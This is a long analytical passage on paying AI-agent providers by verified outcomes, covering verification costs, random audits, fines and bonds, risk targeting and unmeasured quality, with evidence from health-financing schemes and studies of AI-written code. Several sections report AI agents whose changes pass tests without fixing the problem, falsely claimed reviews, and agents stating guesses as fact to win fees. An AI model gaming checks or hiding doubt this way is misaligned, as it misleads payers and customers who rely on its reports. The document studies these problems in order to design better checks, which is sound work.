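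Adding a third checker to watch the second would not solve the problem, because Duflo and colleagues' warning about collusion would apply to the third checker too. The payer loses money on a false pass, so it makes sense for the payer to recheck a few verdicts itself. But the payer gains from false fails, so it should use its findings to decide whether to keep the verifier, and leave decisions about each job's fee to a reviewer whom neither side chose.

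## What verification costs and how much to buy

Assigning verifiers at random, repeating checks and having the payer recheck results all cost money. If checking a $10 task costs $9, paying only for verified success makes little sense, even if the verifier is honest.

### What health schemes spent

In Benin, a pilot funded by the World Bank began paying clinics and hospitals for results in 2012. Antony, Bertone and Barthes (2017), in *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing*, calculated that the pilot spent $958,484 on verification between July 2013 and June 2014, about half as much as the $1,936,075 it paid facilities for their performance.

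This figure leaves out staff time and capital costs. But because the pilot was an experiment, the figure also includes checks on a comparison group of facilities that earned no performance pay. If half of the spending went on that group, an ordinary scheme would have spent closer to 25 cents per dollar.

About 30 of the 50 cents went to community organisations that traced patients. The pilot made little use of their work. The organisations collected data less often than planned and never made the planned unannounced visits, and nobody analysed the patients' answers about satisfaction. They received a fixed sum regardless of how many patients they found. The pilot later suspended these checks while a better procedure was designed.

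Verification also took up 67% of the working hours of 20 field staff, according to their 2015 timesheets, and they complained that this left too little time to coach clinics and analyse results. Facilities waited up to eight months for their money. Antony and colleagues had all worked for the agency that supported the pilot, which makes their criticism more credible because it reflects on their own employer.

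Other schemes report much lower percentages, partly because they count different things. In the table, the first two Burundi figures come from a study that Antony and colleagues cite. The third Burundi figure and the figures for Argentina and Zambia come from Grover and colleagues.

| Scheme | What the cost covers | Cost | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benin, 2013–14 | All checks, without staff time | 50% | Payments to facilities |
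| Burundi, pilot | All checks | 25–30% | The whole budget |
| Burundi, national scheme | All checks | 16% | Total costs |
| Burundi, 2011 | Second checks only, without staff time | 1% | Total spending |
| Argentina | All checks | About 10% | The largest possible bonus |
| Zambia, 2012–14 | A single round of outside checks | 1.5% | Total spending |

Verification's share of administrative costs is harder to determine. De Walque and colleagues cite an estimate by Zeng and colleagues (2021) that third-party verification can take up to a third of these costs. A Center for Global Development page about the same World Bank report puts the share at two thirds in one case. Neither source explains the difference. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of the decentralized facility financing and performance-based financing program* (Zeng, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that facilities in Nigeria received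 $82.5 million, while payments to governments and running costs, including verification, came to $50.4 million. Verification cost 20 cents per dollar paid to facilities if it took a third of the $50.4 million, or 41 cents if it took two thirds.

Vergeer and colleagues compared verification in Afghanistan, Argentina, Burundi, Panama, Rwanda and the United Kingdom, but they used level of effort as a stand-in for cost, so their comparison is a better guide to workloads than to prices.

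Some arrangements are cheaper. In five other districts of Benin, a Belgian-funded scheme had health workers review each other's facilities and groups of patients carry out the second checks. According to *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin*, the two together cost €135,679 in 2016, or about 8 euro cents per inhabitant. The World Bank pilot spent about 40 US cents per inhabitant. The comparison is rough because the schemes may not have checked the same services, and some of the Belgian scheme's technical assistance may have supported its checks.

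### How many claims to check

Benin's pilot checked every facility's claims every month. It rarely punished over-reporting, because officials preferred to discuss the problem. A simple calculation shows that schemes without penalties have to check every claim.

Suppose a provider claims a price P for work that it knows has failed. The payer catches the false claim with probability q, refuses the fee and collects a fine F. Otherwise the provider keeps P. On average, the false claim earns the provider

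(1 − q)P − qF

This is zero or less, so that the claim does not pay, if

q ≥ P/(P + F).

With no fine, the payer must catch every false claim (q = 1), but if the fine is nine times the price, catching one in ten is enough. Becker argued more generally in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that the chance of punishment and its severity are partial substitutes. Increasing severity is usually cheaper, because a larger fine requires no extra inspectors.

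In this example, a $10 task costs $4 to check, which is about eight minutes of work at $30 an hour. The table assumes for now that a check always catches a false claim.

| Fine for a false claim | Share of claims to check | Cost of checking per task | What one wrong rejection costs an honest provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $4.00 | $10 |
| $10 | 50% | $2.00 | $20 |
| $40 | 20% | $0.80 | $50 |
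| $90 | 10% | $0.40 | $100 |
| $490 | 2% | $0.08 | $500 |

Real checks miss some false claims, so the payer has to check more claims to make up for it. With a $90 fine, a verifier that misses 10% of false claims has to check 11% of all claims, and one that misses 57%, like the automatic tests described earlier, has to check 23%. With no fine, an imperfect verifier can't deter false claims, because a provider loses nothing by trying and some of its false claims will get through even if the payer checks everything.

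The health schemes set very different penalties. In Burundi, a health centre whose figures were off by 10% to 20% was supposed to lose 10% of its bonus. A centre that was due $1,000 and claimed $1,150 would gain $150 if nobody noticed and lose about $100 if somebody did. By the formula, the chance of being caught would have to be at least 60% to deter this. But every three months the outside agency checked only 25% of the health centres in a few randomly chosen districts, so a centre's chance of being checked by the agency was below 25%. In their calculations for Zambia, Grover and colleagues assume instead that an over-reporting clinic loses its entire quarterly bonus of about $1,900. A one-in-eleven chance of being caught would then deter a clinic from inflating its claim by $190. This larger penalty requires fewer checks, but a clinic with a careless clerk could lose three months of extra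 money for drugs.

The formula assumes the provider cares only about money. Clinic staff also care about their reputation and patients, so Burundi's checks may have worked better than the formula implies. The formula fits a software company's billing system more closely.

### What sampling doesn't catch

When a fine is just large enough to deter false claims, any that still occur cost the payer nothing on average, because the fines on the claims it catches make up for the fees on those it misses. This holds even if the provider's agent wrongly believes it has succeeded. A payer who checks one task in ten can therefore end up paying roughly what it would have paid if it had checked them all.

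A buyer that checks one task in ten won't know which of the other nine failed. If a failed task was a refund, the shopper is still waiting for the money. Whether to check every task depends on how much an unnoticed failure costs. Suppose 5% of tasks fail, and each failure does $200 of damage unless someone catches it in time. If a check costs $4 per task, it prevents $10 of damage on average, so checking every task is worthwhile even if the provider is completely honest. If each failure does only $20 of damage, the same check prevents $1 of damage on average, and sampling is enough.

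A larger fine or more frequent checks can also make the provider look for failures itself. If the payer checks 20% of tasks and fines the provider $90, the provider loses an average of $10 per false claim. A provider whose agent makes a false claim on one task in ten could spend up to $1 per task finding those claims before billing for them. It may well find them more cheaply than the payer could, since it knows where its agent tends to fail.

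The money recovered from false claims is a poor measure of what checking is worth. In Côte d'Ivoire, Kiendrébéogo and colleagues concluded that the savings from the second checks were probably minimal and might not justify the expense, though they credited the checks with discouraging manipulation. If a check costs $4 and a task pays $10, refused fees would cover the cost of checking only if more than 40% of the claims were false. Checks recover almost nothing when they deter nearly all false claims, but also when there would have been almost none without them. To tell these cases apart, a payer has to vary the rate of checking and see whether the claims change.

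Zambia's pilot could have tested this, because it randomly assigned clinics a 10%, 30% or 100% chance of an outside audit and told them which they had. Grover and colleagues used the assigned chance as an input to their predictions, but they did not say whether it changed how honestly clinics reported.

### What honest providers lose

Verifiers also reject some good work. If the payer checks every task and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of successful ones, an honest provider loses an average of $0.50 per successful $10 task. It will have to raise its price by about 5% to cover this.

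Checking fewer tasks doesn't reduce that loss if the fine rises to compensate. With one task in ten checked and a $90 fine, a wrong rejection affects one successful task in 200 and costs the provider $100, so the average loss is again $0.50 per successful task. It is the same for every row in the table above. But the provider bears more risk. If it completes 20 tasks a month, it would lose about one $10 fee a month under full checking. Under sampling, it would usually lose nothing, but in about one month in ten it would lose at least $100, half of its monthly income. As in the linear model of pay, a provider that dislikes risk will charge extra to bear it.

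A payer can remove most of an honest provider's loss by getting a second opinion before it imposes a fine. If an independent expert charges $20 to re-examine each rejected task and is also wrong 5% of the time, the provider's average loss falls from $0.50 to about 3 cents. The second opinion costs 10 cents per successful task, because few tasks need one. The expert will let some false claims through, so the payer has to sample slightly more tasks.

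Mookherjee and Png suggest another remedy in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989). In their model, the best scheme checks claims at random and rewards people whose claims prove true. In this example, a bonus of about $5 for each task that passes a check would repay an honest provider for almost all its losses from wrong rejections.

### Fines that a provider can't escape

A fine deters only if the payer can collect it. A clinic can't quickly reopen under another name, but the provider of a software agent can abandon its account, register a new one and run the same agent. If the provider expects to do this, F is zero whatever fine the contract sets, and the payer must go back to checking every outcome.

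A bond solves this because the provider deposits the money before starting, perhaps in the same escrow that holds the payer's fee. The bond, B, replaces F in the formula. If the bond stays fixed while prices vary, the payer has to check expensive tasks more often. Otherwise a provider could earn trust on small jobs and cheat on a large one. With a $90 bond, the payer has to check 10% of $10 tasks, half of $90 tasks and 92% of $1,000 tasks.

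The bond also has to grow with the number of unsettled claims. Suppose a provider deposits $90 once, submits 100 false claims for $10 each and disappears. The payer checks ten of them, finds all ten false and keeps the $90. If the payer has already paid for the other 90, the provider has collected $900. To prevent this, either the provider has to deposit $90 for each unsettled claim, or the payer has to hold back all fees until it finishes checking and refuse the whole batch if it finds fraud.

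Bonds have a cost of their own. If each task stays open for 14 days and money costs the provider 10% a year, tying up $90 costs about 35 cents, nearly as much as the 40 cents the payer spends on checking. If checking a task costs m, and tying up one dollar until the task is settled costs i, the total cost per task is

mP/(P + B) + iB

and the cheapest bond is

B = √(mP/i) − P.

In the example, this comes to about $92, so a bond of nine times the price is close to ideal for a provider that can borrow at 10%. For a provider that borrows at 30%, the ideal bond is $49. The payer then has to check 17% of the tasks, and the total cost rises from about $0.75 to $1.24 per task. Settling claims faster helps both providers because it frees the bond sooner.

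The bond is hardest on small and new providers. A provider with $9,000 to deposit can keep 100 tasks open at $90 each, which limits it to about seven tasks a day, or $70 in revenue. A large company can deposit $126,000 and complete 100 tasks a day. Yet the bond is probably least necessary for the large company, which already has a brand and long-term customers to lose. A payer could accept a good record in place of part of the bond, but new providers don't have one, however good their agents are. The payer could let them start with few open tasks and check all of their work, at $4 a task, until they have built a record.

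### Choosing which claims to check

Verifiers can check some services more than others. In Benin, the gap between what facilities claimed and what verifiers confirmed averaged 4% for new family planning users and 51% for patients referred to hospital, and these gaps stayed fairly stable over time. Antony and colleagues therefore favour risk-based verification, which concentrates on the services and facilities most likely to have errors or to cost a lot. How much to spend on a check also depends on the fee. A referral that reached the hospital earned a clinic only about $2, so even a 51% gap meant about $1 of overpayment per claim. That amount could justify checking a whole page of referrals in a register, but not tracing each patient.

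Grover and colleagues tested whether machine learning could choose which clinics to verify better than random selection could. They used their year of data from 140 Zambian clinics and set the threshold for over-reporting at 10%. They compared four statistical methods with two kinds of random selection, one that used a clinic's history and one that didn't. They built the models on the first quarter's data and used them to classify clinics in the next three quarters. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts clinics through a series of simple splits in the data.

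| Method | Measure | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random visits | Visited clinics that over-reported | 19% | 15% | 23% | 20% |
| Half of the visits to clinics that over-reported last quarter | The same | – | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| As many visits as possible to those clinics | The same | – | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Random forest | All clinics classified correctly | 87% | 89% | 85% | 77% |
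| Assuming that every clinic is honest | The same | 81% | 85% | 77% | 80% |

Grover and colleagues conclude that the random forest performs much better than sampling, but their figures don't show this. For random visits, they give the share of visited clinics that had over-reported, while for the models they give the share of all clinics classified correctly, including the honest ones. The last row, which is not in their paper, shows that assuming every clinic was honest would have been right about as often as the random forest, and more often in the fourth quarter, without catching any false reports.

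The random forest's reported precision of 90% and detection rate of 85% are probably averages that include honest clinics. If both figures described only over-reporting clinics, about 95% of all clinics should have been classified correctly, but only 87% were. The right comparison with random visits is precision for over-reporting clinics alone, which is the share of flagged clinics that really had over-reported.

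A bigger problem is that the models' inputs included the verified counts as well as the reported ones. The gap between the two counts defines over-reporting, and a payer learns the verified count only by making the visit that the model is supposed to help it avoid. A model that used only the information available before the visit would almost certainly do worse.

Grover and colleagues calculate that better targeting would cut the net cost of verifying a clinic from $2,039 to $728. The visit costs the same in both cases, so the whole $1,311 saving comes from fines. They assume that visits targeted by the model would find an over-reporting clinic 88% of the time instead of 19%, and that each of these clinics would forfeit its $1,900 bonus. A scheme that doesn't collect its fines, as in Benin, would save nothing.

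The simplest way to choose whom to check is to return to those who over-reported before, and it also has the best support. Visits to clinics that had over-reported in the previous quarter found, on average, roughly two to three times as many false reports as visits to clinics chosen at random. A payer can choose which providers of AI agents to check in the same way, as long as they can't escape their history by changing names.

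### When providers learn the rule

Providers can learn which claims are safe to inflate if a payer publishes its targeting rule or uses it long enough for them to work it out. Suppose a payer receives 1,000 claims of $10 each and can afford 100 checks. If it uses all 100 on the claims that a model considers riskiest, the other 900 are never checked, so no fine can deter false claims among them. If it instead uses 50 checks on the 100 riskiest claims and 50 at random on the rest, every claim has at least a 5.6% chance of being checked. A fine of $170 is then enough to deter false claims in both groups.

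Targeting is therefore better at finding honest mistakes than at stopping deliberate fraud, because honest mistakes don't shift towards the claims least likely to be checked. It can supplement random checks but not replace them. Random checks also keep the model up to date. Grover and colleagues trained theirs on first-quarter data, so later changes in behaviour could not distort the training. In a running scheme, clinics would respond to the checks, which would change the data. Grover and colleagues suggest periodically retraining the model on a new random sample. If the payer instead trained it only on claims that an earlier version had flagged, the model would never learn to detect the kinds of false claim that version missed.

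Zimbabwe has used risk-based checks since 2014. *Results-based financing as a strategic purchasing intervention* reports no evidence of significant gaming, and in the districts run by one of the two organisations in charge, only 2% of facilities now count as high-risk. In the other organisation's districts, the scheme dropped the University of Zimbabwe's outside checks in late 2017 to save money. District nurses now do the monthly checks, though many of them lack vehicles and fuel. Gaming may be rare there, but the scheme would also find less of it because it checks less.

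### Work that is easier to check than to do

Clinics are expensive to check mainly because someone has to travel to them. The cost of checking an agent's work depends more on the kind of work. A mathematical proof may take months to find, but if an agent writes it in a formal language, a program can check every step, usually in minutes. The payer can then check every proof and needs no bond.

| Work | Cheap check | What remains expensive to check |
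|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program verifies each step | Whether the theorem is the one the payer wanted |
| Reconciled accounts | A program compares the balances with the bank's records | Whether each payment is in the right category |
| Bug fix | Automatic tests | Damage to parts of the program that the tests don't cover |
| Translation | A bilingual reader checks a few passages | Mistakes in the rest |
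| Search for security flaws | A tester reproduces each reported flaw | Whether the agent missed any |

A provider can still make false claims about the items in the right-hand column, so the payer should direct its spending on human checks there. For the accounts, a program could compare all the balances for almost nothing, and a bookkeeper could examine the categories of a random 5% of payments.

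A language model can lower the cost of reading agents' records. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading a 50,000-token record of a task costs 25 cents, plus a little for the verdict. Having the model read every record and a person check one task in ten would cost about 65 cents per task, compared with $4 if a person checked every task. But the model's verdict is of little use if the record is misleading, and checking is expensive when the model has to repeat the work. O'Shei put the average cost of a test task with Claude Fable 5.2 at $26.54.

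Checking a claim that something doesn't exist costs nearly as much as the work itself. An agent can demonstrate a security flaw it finds, but if it reports no flaws, the only direct way to check is to search again. The same applies to a lawyer's search for relevant cases, or a review of 10,000 documents for confidential information. If such a job pays $200 and repeating it costs $150, checking every job would add 75% to the price. Checking one in ten would add an average of $15 per job, but would require a bond of $1,800.

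A cheaper way to check this kind of work is to plant known defects in the files and count how many the agent finds. Suppose a payer plants 20 defects and pays only if the agent finds at least 12. Smyth and colleagues measured miss rates of 32% for full reviews and 58% for falsely claimed ones. At those rates, if each defect is equally hard to find, about 16% of the full reviews would fail and about 8% of the falsely claimed ones would pass. Planting more defects would reduce both errors. The payer has to make the planted defects look real and use new ones for each job, since an agent that learns to recognise them could find all 20 and ignore everything else.

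## Quality that the payment does not measure

A payer can check every claim and still get poor work, because the checks cover only part of what the payer wants. A support agent may resolve a complaint but leave the customer annoyed, or a programming agent may fix a bug with code that nobody else can follow. Paying for the checked part can also make the rest worse, even if nobody cheats.

### Two kinds of effort

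*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) extends the linear model of pay to jobs with several tasks. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose the engineers who build a support agent divide their time between raising the number of resolutions, which the contract measures, and making sure the answers are correct, which it does not. Even without a bonus, they do some of both because they take pride in the product or care about its reputation. A bonus for resolutions makes them spend more time on that task. This leaves them busier, so each hour for correctness is harder to spare, and they do less of it.

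Suppose each extra hour spent on resolutions takes h hours away from correctness work, and an hour of correctness work is worth w times as much to the payer as an hour on resolutions. For each extra hour on resolutions, the payer then gains the value of that hour and loses hw times that value. If h is 0.5 and both kinds of work are worth $100 an hour, the payer gains $100 and loses $50. If correctness work is worth $200 an hour instead, the payer loses $100 and so gains nothing overall.

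The symbols keep their earlier meanings: b is the provider's share of the measured result, r its dislike of risk, v the noise and k the steepness of the cost of effort. For measured effort e and unmeasured effort u, let the cost be

k(e²/2 + u²/2 + heu)

less whatever satisfaction the provider gets from the work itself. Raising b by one unit then raises e by 1/[k(1 − h²)]. Each unit of e brings the payer 1 − hw and costs the provider b at the margin, while the extra risk costs rbv. The best share is the one at which the gain and the costs balance:

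(1 − hw − b)/[k(1 − h²)] − rbv = 0

which gives

b = (1 − hw) / [1 + rkv(1 − h²)].

When h is zero, this is the earlier formula, 1/(1 + rkv). The table uses the same values as the earlier example (r = 0.5, k = 1 and v = 2).

| Unmeasured work lost per extra hour of measured work (h) | Relative value of the unmeasured work (w) | Best share (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
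| 0.5 | 3 | Below zero |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.86 |

In the third row, the best bonus is zero even with no noise (v = 0), so better verification of resolutions would not help. The problem is the work that the contract leaves out. In the fourth row, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a penalty for resolutions. A provider could avoid the penalty by resolving less, so in practice the best bonus is also zero.

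Holmström and Milgrom prove an extreme version for a home-remodelling contractor. They assume the contractor can shift time freely between tasks, and that the job is worthless if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured part, such as care over details. With any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor would focus only on speed, so a fixed fee is best even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They suggest this is why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common and such a clause is easy to write. Commercial construction contracts often reward it, because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

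The result fails if the two kinds of effort help each other. In the last row of the table, an hour on resolutions adds half an hour of correctness work, perhaps because both depend on a well-organised set of help articles. The best bonus is then stronger than in the one-task model. The case for a fixed fee also assumes that the provider will do decent work without a bonus. That may be true of a company that fears losing the account, but not of one that expects to disappear after a single job.

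The value of h may be smaller for AI agents than for people. A nurse's hours are limited, whereas a provider can buy more computing power, so resolving one conversation need not take resources from another. But the provider's engineers still have limited time, and training pushes a single model towards whatever earns a high score. The two aims can also conflict within one job. For example, an extra check may reveal that the agent doesn't know the answer, which turns a billable resolution into a free handoff.

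### What clinics left out

Nigeria's performance-based financing shows how coarse a measured result can be. De Walque and colleagues give illustrative fees of $12 for a birth at the facility, $1.20 for an antenatal visit and $0.80 for a fully immunised child. An antenatal visit counts the same whether the nurse does everything on the World Health Organization's list or half of it. In the five African countries they studied, health workers did only about 50% to 60% of what was on the list.

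Researchers observed consultations to find out why and separated three causes: the clinic lacked the equipment, the nurse did not know what to do, or the nurse had the knowledge and the equipment but skipped the step. De Walque and colleagues call the last cause idle capacity, and it explained up to a third of the shortfall.

In Cameroon and Nigeria, performance-based financing had its largest effects on equipment and supplies. It had little effect on most kinds of idle capacity, meaning steps that staff could have carried out but didn't. Where the effects on idle capacity were statistically clear, they were increases.

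This fits the model but does not prove it. Some of the early programmes rewarded only the state of the facility, not what happened during a consultation, so it is unsurprising that equipment improved and clinical care did not. The results don't show whether nurses skipped steps because they were busy earning other fees. The World Bank's *Taking care* finds that two thirds of poor care had causes other than low effort, which limits what any bonus for health workers can achieve.

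A later scheme in the Kyrgyz Republic did improve clinical quality. It used anatomical models to teach staff to care for mothers and newborns, and supervisors supported them afterwards. But the improvement from training appeared in a group of facilities that received no performance pay.

Evidence on neglect also comes from England, where the Quality and Outcomes Framework rewarded family doctors for some activities and not for others. In *Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) followed 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities at 148 practices and compared the results with projections of the trends from before the scheme. In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved faster than before, and the unrewarded ones showed no overall change. By the third year, the unrewarded ones had fallen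 significantly below their projected levels.

The harm was small, and care was still better than before the scheme began. The finding also depends on the assumption that the old trends would have continued. *Record Rewards* (Sutton, Elder and colleagues, 2010) found a benefit in Scotland, where practices also recorded more health information that the scheme did not pay for. The model predicts this when h is negative. A doctor who has a patient's record open to enter one measurement can add another with little extra effort.

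### Treatment that nobody needed

A fee for each service can also encourage services that a patient doesn't need. For antenatal care, De Walque and colleagues could measure only two signs of this: how often staff gave a tetanus vaccination without checking whether the woman had already had one, and how often they started preventive malaria treatment in the first three months of pregnancy, when it may harm the fetus. The rates were generally low but reached 25%.

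These rates describe care in the five countries, not the effect of a bonus. De Walque and colleagues have only limited evidence that performance pay increases unnecessary care in poor countries, and they base their warning partly on experience in high-cost health systems. Still, the incentive exists, because a clinic paid $1.20 for each antenatal visit earns as much from an unnecessary visit as from a useful one.

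A refund agent can make the same kind of mistake by refunding shoppers who only wanted a delivery date. The store could pay for correct refusals, as in the strong refund contract described earlier, but it would also have to check that each case needed a refund decision.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to use

The best evidence on what agents neglect comes from programming, because open-source projects have maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, or "merge". For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Most of the changes had passed automatic tests.

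The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR used this rate to adjust for inconsistency among reviewers, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A payer that owes $100 for every fix that passes therefore pays about $200 for each usable one, plus the cost of identifying which fixes are usable.

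Some changes were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more that passed without fixing the problem. The move from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality of the code.

METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual tools, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The result shows how much these tests missed, but it does not establish a lasting limit on what agents can do.

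Newer models do better, but the problem remains. Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, asked maintainers to write detailed standards for changes to their own projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which the agent had to send every warning message through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the screen. The messages look right now, but if somebody later changes the function, for example to save warnings in a file, the file will contain only the first line of each of these warnings.

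In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks and put more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what a careful programmer would do unasked. For example, if the request mentions a bug that also exists in a similar place, the agent should fix it in both places. A change that breaks a blocking requirement scores zero, and other changes receive a quality score.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in percentage points |
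|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

Four models that score within about seven points of each other on the older version are up to 19 points apart on the newer one. The newer tasks are also larger, so thoroughness doesn't explain the whole difference. The scores are not the share of changes fit to merge, but because no change can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must have met every blocking requirement, and the true share may be higher. The failures also include changes that didn't work, so the scores can't be compared directly with METR's figure of one half.

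Agents that look the same to a payer who counts passes can also write very different code. On a leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 71% of the steps by the benchmark's "core" measure and GPT-6 Astra solved 69%, both at the highest effort setting. But Sol's code scored 0.376 for verbosity, more than twice Astra's 0.158.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) turned reviewers' extra requirements into separate tests, and many working code repairs failed them. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists faults that ordinary tests can miss, including duplicated logic, poor error handling and heavier use of computing resources. Agents' work in other fields can have equivalent faults.

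| What goes unmeasured | Work that could still earn the fee | When the payer may find out |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | A fix that copies the same rule into five places | When somebody has to change the rule |
| Security | An order page that works but also shows other customers' addresses | After a leak or an outside review |
| Side effects | A new discount code that breaks gift cards | When a shopper tries to use a gift card |
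| Candour about doubt | A guess about a warranty, stated as a fact | When the shopper makes a claim, if ever |

Candour is the hardest of these qualities to protect, because the provider can lose its fee when its agent admits doubt. A shopper who reads "I think this is covered, but please check" is more likely to ask for a human than one who reads "Yes, this is covered".

### Evidence that the harm is limited

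Agent-written code that passes human review seems to hold up fairly well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days. Projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex at about half the rate for human-written ones, and changes by Devin at about 1.3 times that rate. The rates for three other agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. None of the five agents' code needed measurably more later editing per line than human-written code, and Claude Code's needed much less.

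Maintainers had already approved these changes and may have rejected or repaired the worst proposals. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged most of Claude Code's proposals, but nearly half of those only after a person had revised them. A payer who drops human review to save money can't expect the same results. Ninety days is also short compared with how long programs stay in use.

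The evidence on the security of AI-written code conflicts. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites several studies that found such code often introduces vulnerabilities, and another that did not find it demonstrably worse than human code. A payer should probably have the code's security checked whether an AI or a human wrote it.

These programming studies show which faults a test-based payment would miss. None of them compares agents whose providers are paid by outcome with agents whose providers are not, so they can't show whether the payment makes those faults more common.

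The public evidence on support agents is even weaker. The two Fin customers who audited their own conversations for false resolutions reached opposite conclusions, and neither tracked whether satisfaction fell as the resolution rate rose. A store can make a similar comparison from its own records. Suppose one version of an agent resolves 67% of conversations, and 5% of the shoppers in those conversations come back with the same problem. A new version resolves 72%, but 14% come back. The provider earns about 7% more from the new version, but the share of problems actually solved falls from about 64% to 62%.

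### Paying for more of the quality

The most direct remedy is to measure more aspects of quality and scale the payment by the resulting score. FrontierCode's grading could serve as a model. A blocking fault, such as a broken feature, would cancel the fee, and lesser faults would reduce it. If a clean fix earns $100 and readability counts for a tenth of the score, a working but unreadable fix would earn $90.

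Some of the checks in FrontierCode take few resources to run. In one, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken program, where useful tests should fail. Another catches some side effects by limiting which files the agent may change and by how much. Holmström and Milgrom treat such limits as substitutes for bonuses when performance is hard to measure.

Writing a good standard takes a lot of work, however. FrontierCode's contributors spent more than 40 hours on each task, including time spent trying to get deliberately bad work to pass. A payer can justify that effort for rules that apply to thousands of fixes, but not for a single fix. Stricter tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests from real projects often check for one particular solution, because their writers wanted to confirm a specific change.

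Agents can also neglect whatever a quality score leaves out. The health schemes that scored equipment got better equipment. A payer who scores readability by the number of comments in the code will get more comments. The score should therefore give the most weight to what matters most, even if that costs more to judge.

Paying in proportion to a graded judgment can penalize good work less than paying on a yes-or-no verdict. In METR's study, maintainers rejected 32% of human-written changes that their projects had once accepted. If those changes were all sound, a provider paid on such verdicts would have to charge 47% more to make up for the rejections. The same maintainers rated the human-written changes, on average, about 90% of the way to being fit to merge. Payment in proportion to that rating would have cost a good programmer about 10% of the fee instead of 32%.

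### Deep checks of a random sample

If judging quality takes an expert, the payer can have one closely examine a random sample of the work and apply the average score to the whole bill. Researchers measured omitted care similarly, by watching some consultations from start to finish. Because any job could be sampled, the provider has a reason to do every job well, as with random checks for false claims.

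Small samples give noisy scores. Suppose half of a provider's thousands of fixes are sound, and an expert examines ten a month. Chance would typically move the score by about 16 percentage points either way. If $2,000 of a $10,000 monthly bill depends on the score, the payment would move by about $320. Examining 100 fixes would cut this to $100, but the review would cost ten times as much. A payer could instead average the score over several months, but this would delay the reward for improvement.

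### Holding back part of the fee

Some faults appear only with time, so the payer can withhold part of the fee for a few months. Agents differ over 90 days, which suggests that such a holdback could reflect the quality of their work. The incentive is weaker than it looks, though, and may not change how agents work.

Suppose a fix costs $1,000 and the payer holds back $200 for 90 days, keeping it if the project undoes the change. If projects undo 5% of fixes, the provider loses an average of $10 per fix. Halving that rate would save it only $5 per fix, so it will spend no more than that on making its work last. If money costs the provider 10% a year, waiting 90 days for the $200 also costs it about $5. Charging the provider more for each failure, in line with the damage, would give it a stronger reason to prevent failures without tying up more of its cash.

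The payer could also abuse a holdback by undoing a good fix and writing it again, which would save $200. A change may also fail because somebody else altered the program around it. An independent reviewer therefore has to decide disputed cases. A 90-day holdback will still miss a security flaw that nobody discovers for two years.

### Leaving part of the fee to judgment

A payer can recognise good work that it could not have described in advance, so part of the fee could depend on the payer's overall opinion of the work at the end of the month. The payer could then take tone, candour and helpful advice into account without defining them. The danger is that it could withhold the money even if it thought the work was good.

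Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) showed in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that a promise to pay a discretionary bonus can hold if both sides expect to keep working together. A store that would lose $3,000 in future savings if its provider left has no reason to withhold a $1,000 bonus. They also found that a good objective measure can undermine the promise, because a payer who breaks the promise can still use a contract based on the objective measure alone. As automatic checks improve, payers may have less to lose by withholding a discretionary bonus.

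Payer discretion suits long relationships between a provider and a large client, but not trades between strangers through an escrow program. In those trades, the payer could at most choose how to divide a fixed pool among several providers, so it would save nothing by being harsh, though it could still play favourites.

### Weaker bonuses and different jobs

If none of this measures enough of the quality, then under the model the bonus should be weaker. A store could pay $0.40 per resolution plus a monthly fee, instead of $0.99 per resolution and no fee. The provider would then gain less from keeping a doubtful conversation away from a human, but it would also gain less from solving hard problems, which paying by outcome was meant to encourage.

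The loss may be smaller than the cut in the bonus suggests. De Walque and colleagues cite evidence from Argentina and Nigeria that performance pay may work mostly because staff learn from it which services matter. If the same is true of software companies, they would learn this from a small bonus too. But a company is more likely than a nurse to respond to the amount.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one party does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A payer could pay one provider for each bug it fixes and pay another a fixed fee to review security and keep the documentation up to date. This works only where the tasks can be separated. Whoever fixes a bug also determines how well the fix is written, so those can't be split between providers.

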